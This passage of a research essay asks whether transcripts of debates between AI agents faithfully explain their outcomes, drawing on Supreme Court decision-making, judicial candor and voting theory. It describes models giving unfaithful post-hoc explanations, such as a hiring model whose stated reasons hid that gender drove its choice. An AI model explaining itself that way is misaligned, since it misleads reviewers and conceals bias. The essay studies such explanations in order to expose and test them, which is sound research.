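# Whether deliberation transcripts between AI agents faithfully explain the outcomes they produce

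## What a deliberation transcript is, and what it would mean for it to explain a decision

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a preset procedure then reduces their answers to one. Each agent is a running instance of a large language model with its own instructions. Researchers developed the method to make models more accurate, and the literature has grown fast. Of the 141 studies that Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, 14 were from 2023 and 70 from 2025. Most of this work uses general-knowledge and mathematics questions, whose answers researchers can check. Some of it concerns medical diagnosis, fake news, software security and legal argument, where the people affected may also want to know the reasons for an answer.

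The *transcript* of a debate consists of the messages the agents exchange before the group reaches an outcome, and excludes anything an agent writes privately. The *outcome* is the group's final answer or decision, whether a vote, a judge model or a summarizing agent produces it. Because the transcript is in ordinary language, developers often present it as the reason for the outcome. *Aetheria* (2025), which describes a content-moderation system, says the process of debate "serves as a natural, human-readable explanation". *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), which describes a simulated juvenile courtroom, more cautiously recommends treating debate transcripts only as plausible explanations, because the agents' stated confidence did not track their accuracy. That finding is more about calibration than explanation, since an agent can report exactly what drove its answer and still be overconfident.

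Since the 1940s, political scientists who study courts have asked whether a court's *opinion*, its published reasons for a decision, states what really determined the judges' votes. Their methods and disputes apply in part to AI agents. Working out which parts apply requires a clear description of how courts and AI agents each reach decisions, and a testable definition of "explain".

### From initial answers to an outcome

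Many debates follow a protocol that Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formalize in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. In round 0 each agent answers the question and gives its reasoning before it sees any other agent's message. This is its *initial answer*. In each later round the agent receives the question again, along with its own last response and those of its *peers*, the other agents in the discussion. It is prompted to use the peers' reasoning "as additional advice", update its answer and explain itself. Formally, agent *i*'s response in round *t* is a random draw from its model, given the question and all the agents' responses from round *t* − 1. Wynn and colleagues ran two such rounds and took the majority answer at the end as the outcome.

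One of their test questions makes a short example. A man is choosing between two venues for a party. The first charges a flat $200, and food there costs a further $5 a guest. The second charges $25 a guest with food included. At how many guests do the two cost the same? The correct equation, 200 + 5*n* = 25*n*, gives 10. An agent that overlooks the food solves 200 = 25*n* and gets 8. Here is an invented run with three agents:

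| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial answers) | 10; counts the food at $5 a guest | 8; divides $200 by $25 | 8; divides $200 by $25 |
| 1 | 10; points out that B and C left out the food | 10; accepts the point about food | 8; repeats its division |
| 2 | 10; no change | 10; no change | 10; reports finding the food cost on rechecking |

The final vote is three to none for 10. A vote on the initial answers would have gone two to one for 8.

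Designs differ mainly in who decides the outcome. Of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues coded, 52.3% have the agents decide collectively and 39.1% leave the decision to a judge model, which usually reads the whole discussion but sometimes sees only a summary. Among the 97 designs with an explicit rule for reaching a result, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% continue until the agents are unanimous or run out of rounds. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a judge protocol in which the agents discuss for three rounds and each writes a final solution. A new, neutral agent then writes its own answer using the reasoning in those solutions. Under the voting protocols in the same paper, if the agents reach no decision before the rounds run out, the first agent's solution stands, so the speaking order determines the outcome even if no message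 mentions it.

A *summarizing agent* writes the group's final explanation after the discussion, and in some systems it also decides the answer. Motger and colleagues found a summarizer in 21.9% of designs, but their category includes agents that only shorten the debate to save space. A system with a summarizing agent produces two texts, the transcript and the report on it, which readers can easily confuse.

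### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

The standard vocabulary comes from research on single models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. They illustrated the difference with a system that pairs a predictive model with a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator will produce reasons people find good, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the prediction. They also considered a judge who uses a model's forecast of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because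 it gives the judge no cause for suspicion.

Reading more carefully does not close this gap. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that users decide better with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, though the highlighting does not reflect how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg were equally wary of calling any method interpretable by design, because that claim needs the same tests as any other. So does the claim that a debate explains itself because it takes place in the open.

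A *faithful explanation* of a group decision names the factors that caused the outcome and does not credit factors that had no effect. A *post-hoc rationalization* consists of reasons composed to support a decision already made on other grounds. A rationalization may contain only true statements and valid arguments, but it misrepresents what caused the decision.

The definition can be tested by changing a factor in the decision. The outcome should change if the explanation credits that factor and stay the same if the explanation leaves it out. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second case with GPT-3.5 choosing between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, each described with a line about character and skills. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of cases,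 age in 62%, and gender in none. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the older candidate, now a woman, went from 26% of the choices to 70%, and the explanations still never mentioned gender.

They also turned the test into a measure. Take a question *x* and a factor *C* that appears in it. The causal effect of *C* compares the model's answers to *x* with its answers to versions of *x* that differ only in *C*:

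CE(*x*, *C*) = the average, over alternative values *c′*, of D( P(answer | *x* with *C* = *c′*) ‖ P(answer | *x*) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they become more different. The explanation-implied effect, EE(*x*, *C*), is the probability that the model's explanations, for the original question and its altered versions, present *C* as having influenced the answer. Faithfulness on *x* is the Pearson correlation between the CE and EE scores across all the factors in the question. A value near 1 means that the explanations cite more influential factors more often. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that cited a decisive factor in only one explanation out of twenty could still score well if it cited weaker factors even less often.

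Tests of this sort can miss arguments that contributed to a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg described erasure, in which a researcher deletes the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. They noted that this method assumes each part contributes independently, an assumption they did not endorse. If either of two arguments would have been enough, deleting one changes nothing, so it wrongly appears to have played no part. They also expected perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, because explanations lose information by simplifying. They instead called for assessing the degree to which an explanation is faithful for a given model and kind of input. The same applies to transcripts, which may be better evidence of how agents solve arithmetic problems than of how they make hiring decisions.

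### Three claims a reader may draw from a transcript

A transcript is more complicated than a lone model's explanation because other agents read the messages. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects the decision process) from causal faithfulness (whether the prediction depends on the reasoning text the model generated). A message in a debate may misreport why its author holds an answer and still change a peer's answer. Three claims therefore need separate evidence.

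**Why one agent holds its answer.** In the example, agent A says it holds its answer because of the cost of food. One half of the causal test is to make the food free at the first venue as well, which lowers the correct answer to 8. If A now answers 8, its stated reason passes this half. If A still answers 10, perhaps because its model was trained on this well-known problem, its reasoning about food was a rationalization, which correctly justified the original answer but didn't produce it. The other half is to change details A never mentions, such as the host's name, and check that the answer stays the same.

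*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a transcript alone cannot establish when a peer changed a model's decision or what in the message changed it. Agent C, for example, reports that it found the food cost on rechecking. That may be true, but C may also have followed A's argument or yielded because both peers disagreed with it, and its last message is compatible with all three explanations. The prompt also tells every agent to examine its peers' solutions, so an agent may refer to a peer only because it was told to. The minimum remedy is a *no-peer control*, a matched run in which the agent reconsiders its answer without seeing any peer's message. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a control with five GPT-4o agents, on questions where the initial answers disagreed. The agent changed its answer without any peer input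 in 37% of cases. On the same benchmark, the rate ranged from about 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so no single correction will work for every model's transcripts.

A claim about **why the group decided as it did** depends on the decision rule as well as on the agents. Under majority vote, B's change in round 1 turned a two-to-one majority for 8 into a two-to-one majority for 10. C's later change only made the vote unanimous, so whatever persuaded C doesn't help explain the outcome. If the rule had required unanimity, C's change would have decided the outcome, even with an identical transcript. Influence on individual agents can also cancel out when votes are counted. Hao and colleagues found that, on the disputed questions, reading peers' full reasoning raised individual accuracy to 45.87%, compared with 42.17% for agents that reconsidered alone. But across all the questions,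 the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Peer reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 correct ones wrong.

When a judge model makes the decision, the third claim changes again, because the debaters' reasons matter only to the extent that they affected the judge. The judge's stated reasons are another explanation to test.

### How the US Supreme Court reaches a decision

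The US Supreme Court has nine justices, who normally serve for life and choose nearly all the cases they hear. U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures* officially describes how they proceed. The parties file written briefs, and then their lawyers argue in public for about half an hour a side, mostly answering the justices' questions. Within days the justices meet alone in conference. The Chief Justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, each without interruption.

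The justices then take a *conference vote*, a private vote held before anyone writes an opinion. According to U.S. Courts, voting begins after everyone has spoken, again from the Chief Justice down. *Behind the Velvet Curtain* (Black and Johnson, 2018) instead describes each justice giving views and a vote in the same turn. In that case, the most junior justice hears eight votes before speaking, which would matter to anyone looking for signs of influence in the conference.

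After the vote, the Chief Justice assigns the opinion to a member of the majority. If the Chief Justice is in dissent, the most senior justice in the majority assigns it. The author circulates drafts, and colleagues comment, ask for changes and eventually sign on. A majority must agree to the whole text before the Court issues it. The conference vote does not bind the justices, so signing on is in effect the final vote. Black and Johnson cite a count from the Court under Chief Justice Burger in which at least one justice changed position in 36.6% of cases. On rare occasions, enough justices switch after reading the drafts that a dissent becomes the opinion of the Court. A justice who accepts the result but rejects the reasoning may publish a concurring opinion, and dissenters may publish their own opinions.

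The public sees the Supreme Court's oral arguments and opinions, but the justices' conference is secret. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works* quotes Justice Blackmun, who thought the Court could not function without that secrecy. Privacy lets justices state a first view and then give it up under what Blackmun called "the honing effect of conference and agreement and disagreement". Outsiders know about these meetings mostly from notes that retired justices left in their papers.

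Besides explaining a decision, an opinion can also set a rule for later cases. Cameron and Kornhauser (2017), in *Theorizing the U.S. Supreme Court*, distinguish the *disposition* of a case, meaning which party wins, from the *rule* that the Court lays down. They represent a rule as a function from cases to dispositions. With a speed limit, for example, the case is a car's speed, and the rule classifies every possible speed as lawful or unlawful. The Supreme Court always has to dispose of the case before it, but its main business is making rules for later ones. Justices therefore write with future cases in mind, and they may include a sentence for the sake of the rule even if it didn't affect anyone's vote.

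### Three models of judicial decision

The *legal model* holds that justices decide by applying law to facts, where law means precedent, the plain meaning of the Constitution and statutes, and the intent of those who wrote them. If the model is right, an opinion that sets out these materials faithfully explains the decision, at least in outline. The best-known objection comes from the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth in *Models of Decision Making* (2002), a chapter of their book on the Court. Both sides in a Supreme Court case can usually cite precedents and usually claim support from the text or the framers' intent. Segal and Spaeth concluded that if nobody can measure in advance which side has the better legal case, the model explains nothing, because it fits any result. They object that the model, as usually stated, can't be put to the causal test, since it does not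 specify which change in the legal materials would have changed the vote.

Segal and Spaeth's alternative, the *attitudinal model*, holds that justices vote according to their ideological attitudes toward the facts of a case. In their illustration, Rehnquist voted as he did because he was extremely conservative and Marshall because he was extremely liberal. The model grew out of legal realism, a 1920s movement whose members doubted that judges decide mechanically, and out of the vote counts that C. Herman Pritchett began in the 1940s. According to *Judicial Behavior* (Epstein and Waterbury 2020), the model holds that justices are free to vote this way when they serve for life, sit on a court of last resort and control which cases they take. It treats the legal reasoning in an opinion as largely a post-hoc rationalization. The evidence for the model is mostly how well ideology predicts votes.

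In the *strategic model*, judges still pursue policy goals but are not free to act on them alone. Walter Murphy sketched the model in 1964, and Lee Epstein and Jack Knight gave it its standard form in 1998. In Epstein and Waterbury's account, judges act to attain goals, they know that success depends on what colleagues, Congress and the president want and are likely to do, and institutions structure these dealings. A justice may then sign a second-best opinion to hold a majority together. The negotiated opinion can misstate its author's reasons, even if the author is sincere about the law, because five people had to accept the wording. This may be the most useful of the models for the comparison with AI agents, since it attributes the distortion to the procedure for producing the text and requires no assumption about what the members privately care about.

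### Matching the court to the agents

Some developers have modeled their systems on courts. In *SAMVAD* (2025), a simulation of judicial deliberation in India, adjudicator agents form a bench and hear counsel agents for each side. In every round, the adjudicators state whether they lean toward guilty or not guilty or are undecided, and give a detailed justification. Most debates between agents aren't set up as court proceedings, but their stages still roughly correspond to those of a court.

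| Court | Agents | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs and oral argument | The question and any documents in the prompt | Fair; agents usually hear no advocates |
| A justice's view before conference | Initial answer | Close, except that every agent's initial answer is on file |
| Discussion in conference | Messages between agents | Close |
| Conference vote | Answers that agents state during the discussion | Fair; neither binds, and colleagues see both |
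| Assignment of the opinion | Choice of a summarizing agent | Weak; the designer chooses before the discussion starts |
| Circulated drafts, signing on | Usually nothing | Poor; agents seldom approve the report |
| Final vote | Majority vote, or a judge model's ruling | Close for a vote, poor for a judge model |
| Published opinion | Summarizing agent's report | Close in function |
| Justices' notes of the conference | Transcript | Close, though the transcript is complete |

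As the last two rows show, the transcript's closest counterpart is the record of the conference, which contains what members told one another while the result was still open. Outsiders read opinions for reasons, as they do transcripts, but an opinion is much more like a summarizing agent's report, because one author writes it after the vote, for the public and on behalf of a group. Findings that opinions omit what drove the votes therefore apply most directly to summarizing agents. Applying them to transcripts takes a further argument, because a message written to persuade a peer can go wrong in different ways from a text written to justify a result.

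A transcript is also a better record than conference notes. It is verbatim and available immediately, while the notes are one participant's shorthand, which scholars see only after the justice has retired. A researcher can also question an agent separately and get a *private answer*, a reply that its peers never see. Courts offer no record this private, because even the conference vote, which is hidden from the public, takes place in front of eight colleagues.

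A larger difference is that researchers can routinely rerun a decision by agents with one argument removed, which is impossible with judges. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes a five-agent committee that spends 20 rounds choosing among three designs for universal health coverage. After each turn, the agent records its preferences in numbers. The researchers replay the discussion and check whether a change in the transcript later affects those preferences or alters only text that the committee does not use. Such interventions let researchers study causes in a single case, whereas scholars of courts have had to infer them from patterns across many. Commercial models are harder to rerun because a provider can change them without notice. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) warns for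 this reason that others may be unable to regenerate its hosted-model transcripts exactly.

Finally, agents are often copies of one model. In 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues coded, all the agents in a debate shared the same base model. Nine justices differ in background and outlook, and the attitudinal model uses such differences to predict their votes. Identical agents offer few of them. A bias they all share would push every vote the same way, with no dissenter to point it out, so the transcript could look like nine independent confirmations of a reason that none of the agents acted on. Batra and colleagues similarly note that agreement after discussion may be several pieces of evidence or a single decision that the others copied. Agents also seem to agree more readily than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning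 task* reports that agents given the starting beliefs of real discussion groups converged more than the people had. An agents' debate is therefore less likely to end with a lone holdout, who in a court would publish a dissent and so leave a rival account of the case.

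## Theoretical arguments about what a group's stated reasons can explain

In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Joseph Hutcheson (1929), who had been a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven years, described how he decided hard cases. He said he studied all the evidence and argument, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, and only then looked for legal categories that would support the result. He distinguished the decision from the opinion, which he called the "apologia" for it. In one patent case, he announced from the bench that he would wait for his hunch. The hunch favored the inventor, and he then wrote an opinion with so much legal reasoning that even the lawyer who had no patience for hunches accepted it.

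Hutcheson denied only that the reasoning printed in an opinion is the process that produced the decision. His hunch came after he had read the briefs, so the arguments in them could have shaped it. He also doubted that judges can always recover the process behind a decision, because once the case is over the path to it "becomes wholly lost to view". His evidence was his own experience and the remarks of other judges and scholars. If the path is lost to view, his account of it is open to the same doubt. His observation about appeals is easier to check. He had known judges with excellent judgment whose decisions higher courts affirmed, but hardly ever for the reasons the judges gave.

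Unlike Hutcheson, the lawyer and fellow legal realist Jerome Frank was not content with this state of affairs. In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), Frank argued that judges usually work backward from a conclusion, and that the belief in legal certainty hides this from them. In *Beyond Candor*, Altman (1990) summarizes Frank's explanation that this belief replaces a child's faith in an all-powerful father. According to Regier (2022), in *Two Views of the Legal Cathedral*, the realists exposed the hunch because they hoped that judges who recognized their own discretion would use it more humanely and responsibly.

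A decision may rest on reasons that are stated only afterward. *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch* (Berger, 2013) draws on research that defines intuition as the recognition of a pattern stored in memory. An experienced judge might sense at once that a case resembles an old precedent, but identify the precedent only while writing the opinion. The opinion would still give the actual basis for the decision. Likewise, when an agent states its answer before its reasons, those reasons may be the actual grounds for the answer or a post-hoc rationalization, and the order of the sentences doesn't show which.

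### Finding a decision and justifying it

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom gave the standard reply to the realists in *The Judicial Decision* (1961), arguing that reaching a conclusion is a different process from showing that it is legally right. Hutcheson himself quoted a physicist who credited imagination with taking Newton from a falling apple to a falling moon, but nobody tests the theory of gravitation by asking how Newton thought of it. On Wasserstrom's view, an opinion is a justification, and readers should judge it by how well the law and the facts support the result, even if the realists are right that the judge reached that result by a hunch.

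Wasserstrom's argument defends the opinion by giving up the claim that it explains the decision. Transcripts can be defended in the same way. In the party-venue problem, agent A's point about the cost of food is correct whatever led A to answer 10. A developer can therefore rely on Wasserstrom to claim that the transcript contains a valid argument, but not that it gives the reason for the outcome.

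The reply also works better for questions where a sound argument can support only one answer, as in arithmetic. In Supreme Court cases, as Segal and Spaeth objected, both sides can usually find precedents. A skilled writer could then justify either result, so a good justification is weak evidence of why the court chose the result it did. The same is often true of hiring decisions.

### Sincere reasons and true causes

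Legal scholars have also debated whether judges owe the public more than a good justification. David Shapiro defended judicial candor in a well-known 1987 article. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon, 2017) takes as Shapiro's formal answer his statement that a problem of candor arises only when a judge "writes or supports a statement he does not believe to be so".

*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) defends a similar duty against an objection close to Wasserstrom's reply. The legal philosopher Martin Golding had argued that a judge's sincerity is irrelevant to whether a decision is justifiable, since that depends on how well the judge reasoned. Schwartzman accepts that a judge may offer a sufficient reason without believing it, or sincerely offer a bad one, but he argues that judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons when they believe them. He adds that if judges hide the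 actual grounds of a decision, the public cannot examine them, and critics might refute the published reasons without addressing the real ones.

Yet a judge can be sincere in Schwartzman's sense and still leave out the reason that mattered most to them. In his example, three judges agree on the result of a case. Judge J thinks either of two reasons, R1 and R2, would be enough, and prefers R1. Judges K and L accept R2 and reject R1. J therefore writes a unanimous opinion that rests on R2 alone. Schwartzman calls this sincere, because J believes R2 is sufficient, but not candid in the sense of disclosing everything relevant.

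Under the causal test, the opinion faithfully explains the court's decision, even though it omits R1, J's favorite reason. If K and L voted only because of R2, they would switch sides without it, and the court would decide the other way by two votes to one. Removing R1 would change no votes, because R2 would still be enough for J. A summarizing agent could likewise omit much of what influenced one agent and still correctly explain the group's outcome.

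Fallon distinguishes the obligation of judicial candor from the ideal. The obligation requires judges to advance only arguments they believe valid, avoid deliberately misleading readers, and try to make clear how they could find their reasons adequate. The ideal also includes disclosing the moral and policy judgments that motivated them. But in Fallon's view, a judge who omits even a decisive part of their thinking normally breaches no duty. An opinion can therefore meet every obligation of candor without faithfully explaining the decision.

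Altman goes further and suggests that judges should perhaps be candid without being introspective. He defines candor as never offering reasons one knows one does not find persuasive. A judge who wrongly believes that the law dictated a decision meets that standard. Altman thinks the false belief may even be useful, because judges whose self-esteem depends on following the law may follow it more closely. Shapiro had explicitly set self-deception aside.

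These duties all concern what judges believe their reasons are, and people can be wrong about their reasons. It is unclear whether AI agents have any beliefs that their messages could sincerely report. The causal test avoids that question because it depends only on what the agents do.

### When a good justification is enough

Whether Wasserstrom's reply suffices depends on what the reader wants to do with the transcript.

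| Use of the transcript | What the reader needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a calculation or a proof | A good justification | Each step can be verified, however the agents found it |
| Asking a reviewer to decide the case afresh | A good justification | The reviewer needs to know whether the result is supportable |
| Looking for bias | The true cause | Valid reasons can accompany a biased choice |
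| Telling a rejected applicant what to change | The true cause | Repairing a fault that had no effect won't help |
| Predicting the next decision | The true cause | A factor that nobody mentioned may act again |
| Repairing the system | The true cause | The developer must find the message or instruction responsible |
| Setting a rule for later decisions | A good justification, if later decisions follow it | The rule governs future cases even if it did not produce this one |

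Stated reasons can shape later decisions more easily in courts than in discussions between AI agents. Later judges read an opinion and treat it as binding or at least persuasive, so a reason that influenced no one in the first case may decide a later one. Agents in a new discussion normally don't see the old transcript, so the earlier reasons don't affect them unless the developer includes those reasons in their instructions.

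The nurse-hiring example from *Walk the Talk?* shows why a search for bias needs the true cause of a decision. Gender drove the model's choice, but its explanations cited character and skills. Because those are good grounds for choosing a nurse, the explanations would have satisfied a reader who wanted only a justification.

### A majority decision without majority reasons

An individual's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a group can lack a common explanation even when every member is honest and fully understands its own reasons. Suppose three agents vote on a loan, and all accept the lender's rule to approve it only if income and collateral are both sufficient.

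| | Is income sufficient? | Is collateral sufficient? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent E | Yes | No | No |
| Agent F | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The group rejects the loan, but a report of only what most agents think would imply approval. Most agents find the income sufficient, most find the collateral sufficient, and the lender approves loans that meet both conditions. To support the rejection, the report would have to find fault with the income or the collateral, and two of the three agents disagree with each criticism. E and F do agree that at least one condition fails, but under the lender's rule that only restates the rejection, and it contradicts the majority's findings on the two conditions.

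The causes of the rejection are nevertheless clear. If E had accepted the collateral, or F the income, that agent would have voted yes and the loan would have passed by two votes to one. D could have changed its mind about either condition without affecting the result. A faithful explanation therefore has to cite two minority opinions, E's rejection of the collateral and F's rejection of the income, along with the rule that the group counted votes on the loan itself.

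The applicant could have secured the loan with enough extra collateral to satisfy E or enough extra income to satisfy F, even though a majority of the panel found each one adequate. A summarizing agent that writes "the panel found the income insufficient" names a real cause of the rejection but attributes F's view to the whole panel. If the agent instead reports the majority's view of each condition, its summary supports approving a loan that the panel rejected.

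*The One and the Many* (Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, 1993) analyzes this problem, known as the *doctrinal paradox*, for courts with several judges. A court can vote on the result, as the agents did here, or vote on each issue and then apply the law to the answers. The second procedure approves the loan, even if the transcript is identical.

A better voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that when a group judges connected propositions, such as two conditions and their conjunction, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give all members equal weight, treat every proposition in the same way and always produce complete and consistent group judgments. Voting on each condition and deducing the conclusion treats the propositions differently, because nobody votes on the conclusion. A judge model that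 forms its own view of the whole case can give one coherent set of reasons, but the members no longer have equal weight.

The paradox arises only with a particular pattern of disagreement, and discussion may remove that pattern. If F persuades E that the collateral is sufficient, the loan passes and the majority's reasons support the result. How often the paradox survives discussion therefore depends on whether discussion tends to change agents' views, and in which direction.

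### Why average accuracy can stay the same while answers change

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue mathematically that debate does not, on average, make an agent more likely to be right. In their model, each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that the agent will give it. In each round, all the agents answer at the same time. Each agent then adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent it observed giving that answer, including itself.

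Let *a* be an agent's weight on the right answer and *S* its total weight, so that its belief in the right answer is *p* = *a*/*S*. Suppose it reads *n* answers, of which *c* are right. Its new belief is

*p*′ = (*a* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*)

Before the answers arrive, the expected value of *c* is the sum of the beliefs of the agents being read. If their average belief equals the agent's own, that sum is *np*. Since *a* = *pS*, the expected new belief is

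E[*p*′] = (*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

A sequence is a *martingale* if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The condition on average belief holds when the agents start with identical weights and all read one another. It can fail when some agents cannot see others, such as when three agents are in a line and only the middle one sees both neighbors. If agents start with different beliefs, an individual's belief may drift, but Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if all the agents read one another and have the same total weight.

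A small case shows what the theorem allows. Three identical agents choose between two answers and start with one unit of weight on each, so each believes in the right answer to degree 0.5. After one exchange the possibilities are:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 |

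The probability-weighted average of the new beliefs is 0.5, the same as the agents' initial belief. But every agent's belief moved away from 0.5 in all four cases, and the changes cancel only when averaged across many discussions. Changes in the majority votes in Hao and colleagues' experiment canceled in the same way, so the unchanged average there is a poor reason to conclude that the messages made no difference to a particular vote.

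The theorem concerns each agent's expected belief, not the accuracy of the group's vote. If each of the three agents starts with two units on the right answer and one on the wrong one, its expected belief stays at two thirds after the exchange, but the chance that a majority is right falls from 74.1% to 72.4%. This happens because voting works best when errors are independent, and agents that have all learned from the same three answers are more likely to be wrong together.

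Experiments by Choi and colleagues are broadly consistent with this. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a vote on the initial answers averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best debate format and 72.1% for a single agent. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Most of the benefit of using several agents came from counting their answers. The results also depended on how answers were extracted from the agents' text. On a set of school mathematics problems, debate led voting by 75.3% to 67.0% under an older extraction method, but voting led by 94.0% to 88.7% under a more reliable one.

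The agents' mean accuracy before any vote is the direct check on the martingale, and Choi and colleagues describe it as essentially flat. On a test of choosing how a passage continues, Qwen's mean accuracy was 79.0% in the first round and 78.7% in the fifth. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, and Llama's accuracy in arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two rounds. The logic test had only 126 questions and the arithmetic test only 100, so some of the movement may be noise. Still, a nine-point drop is hard to call flat, and it may mean that real agents respond to something the model leaves out.

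In another experiment, the researchers froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, the group's accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate and 54.0% for a vote with no debate. This isn't a usable method, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance, but the result suggests that agents in ordinary debates often find the right answer and then switch to a wrong one. Some agents may have found the right answer just by answering again, so showing that the messages helped would require a control in which agents answer again without seeing their peers' messages.

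The model's most important assumption for anyone reading a transcript is that agents count answers and ignore arguments. A message that exposes a peer's mistake and a message that repeats it each add one unit of weight. In the party-venue example, A points out the missing cost of food, which leads B to abandon an answer that two of the three agents gave. The model cannot represent an argument that deserves more weight than the number of agents who make it. The theorem therefore cannot show that arguments have no effect, because the model already assumes this.

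If some agents did behave this way, their transcripts would be misleading. The messages would change answers, sometimes decisively, but only through the answers they contained. An agent that cited a peer's argument to explain its change of mind would be rationalizing after the fact, even if the argument was sound and the peer's message had caused the change. Experiments could test whether real agents respond to the argument or to the count of answers by replaying a discussion with one of the two altered.

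## Predicting outcomes from what the reasons leave out

Since nobody can rerun a Supreme Court case, political scientists have checked how well facts that opinions never mention, such as a justice's politics, predict votes. If they predict votes well, the published reasons may have mattered less than they appear to. Researchers have begun to run the same test on AI agents, using an agent's initial answer or the answer its model usually gives as the predictor.

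### Newspaper editorials and votes

A useful predictor of votes must come from a source other than the votes. The Martin–Quinn score, a common measure of ideology, estimates a justice's left-right position from that justice's votes, so using it to explain those votes is circular. In 1989 Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover avoided this problem by using newspaper editorials published before the Senate confirmed each nominee. They scored each editorial 1 if it described the nominee as liberal, 0.5 if moderate and 0 if conservative, then averaged the results to get the Segal–Cover score. William Brennan scored 1, Sandra Day O'Connor 0.415 and Antonin Scalia 0.

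Segal and Cover found a correlation of 0.80 between these scores and the justices' votes in civil liberties cases. Segal and Harold Spaeth later reported 0.76 for the years 1953 to 1999. Howard Gillman (2003), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, objected that civil liberties cases divide liberals from conservatives most sharply, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the Court's work. In their reply, Segal and Spaeth repeated the calculation for all the Court's cases and found a correlation of 0.757, compared with 0.758 for civil liberties cases alone.

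That is a good answer to Gillman's charge of selection, but the correlation describes each justice's average, not individual votes. If the justices' shares of liberal votes ranged only from 45% to 55%, exactly in line with their scores, the correlation would be 1, yet someone who knew the scores would guess a single vote correctly little more than half the time. The real differences are much wider, but the correlation alone doesn't show that. The score also cannot change after the appointment. Harry Blackmun scored 0.115 but ended his career among the Court's liberals. Segal (2017), in *All Relationships Dissipate Except This*, nevertheless expected the link between editorials and votes to last, partly because interest groups now take a larger part in politics.

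Gillman also questioned how Spaeth, who built the standard database of votes, decided which votes were liberal. Spaeth coded *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, as conservative. That label matches the winner's politics, but the Court's equal protection reasoning could count as liberal. According to Gillman, Spaeth said at a conference that he had no rule for such choices. Segal and Spaeth replied that checks on the coding found 98.6% agreement for decisions under Chief Justice Warren and 99.5% under Chief Justice Burger. But two coders can agree because both know how the conservative justices voted. Gillman proposed coding the direction of a case before the justices reveal their votes.

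### Dissenters and the precedents they opposed

*The Influence of Stare Decisis on the Votes of United States Supreme Court Justices* (Segal and Spaeth, 1996) tests whether justices follow precedents they originally opposed. *Stare decisis* is the principle that courts should stand by their earlier decisions. Segal and Spaeth examined 346 votes that dissenters from landmark decisions cast in later cases on the same issue. Dissenters have to choose between the precedent and their own preference, whereas a justice who joined the decision and later follows it may be doing so for either reason. The dissenters kept to their earlier position in 90.8% of these votes and switched to the precedent in 9.2%, including five switches by Lewis Powell that all came from a single case.

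Justices who had agreed with the precedent cite it as a reason in their opinions, but if dissenters so rarely give way to a precedent, its supporters would probably have voted the same way without it. This inference assumes that both groups give precedent similar weight.

Knight and Epstein (1996), in *The Norm of Stare Decisis*, replied that precedent can constrain justices without deciding their votes. On their account, a justice settles for a rule other than the one they prefer because colleagues and the public expect the Court to respect precedent. This changes the opinion but not the vote, so counting votes would miss the effect. *How Supreme Court Justices Respond to Litigant Requests to Overturn Precedent* studied 44 cases in which the Court considered overturning a precedent. It found that most justices voted to keep precedents more than half the time, but only four of the 13 did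 so across ideological lines. Precedent seems to matter to many justices mainly when they find the result acceptable.

### A contest between a statistical model and legal experts

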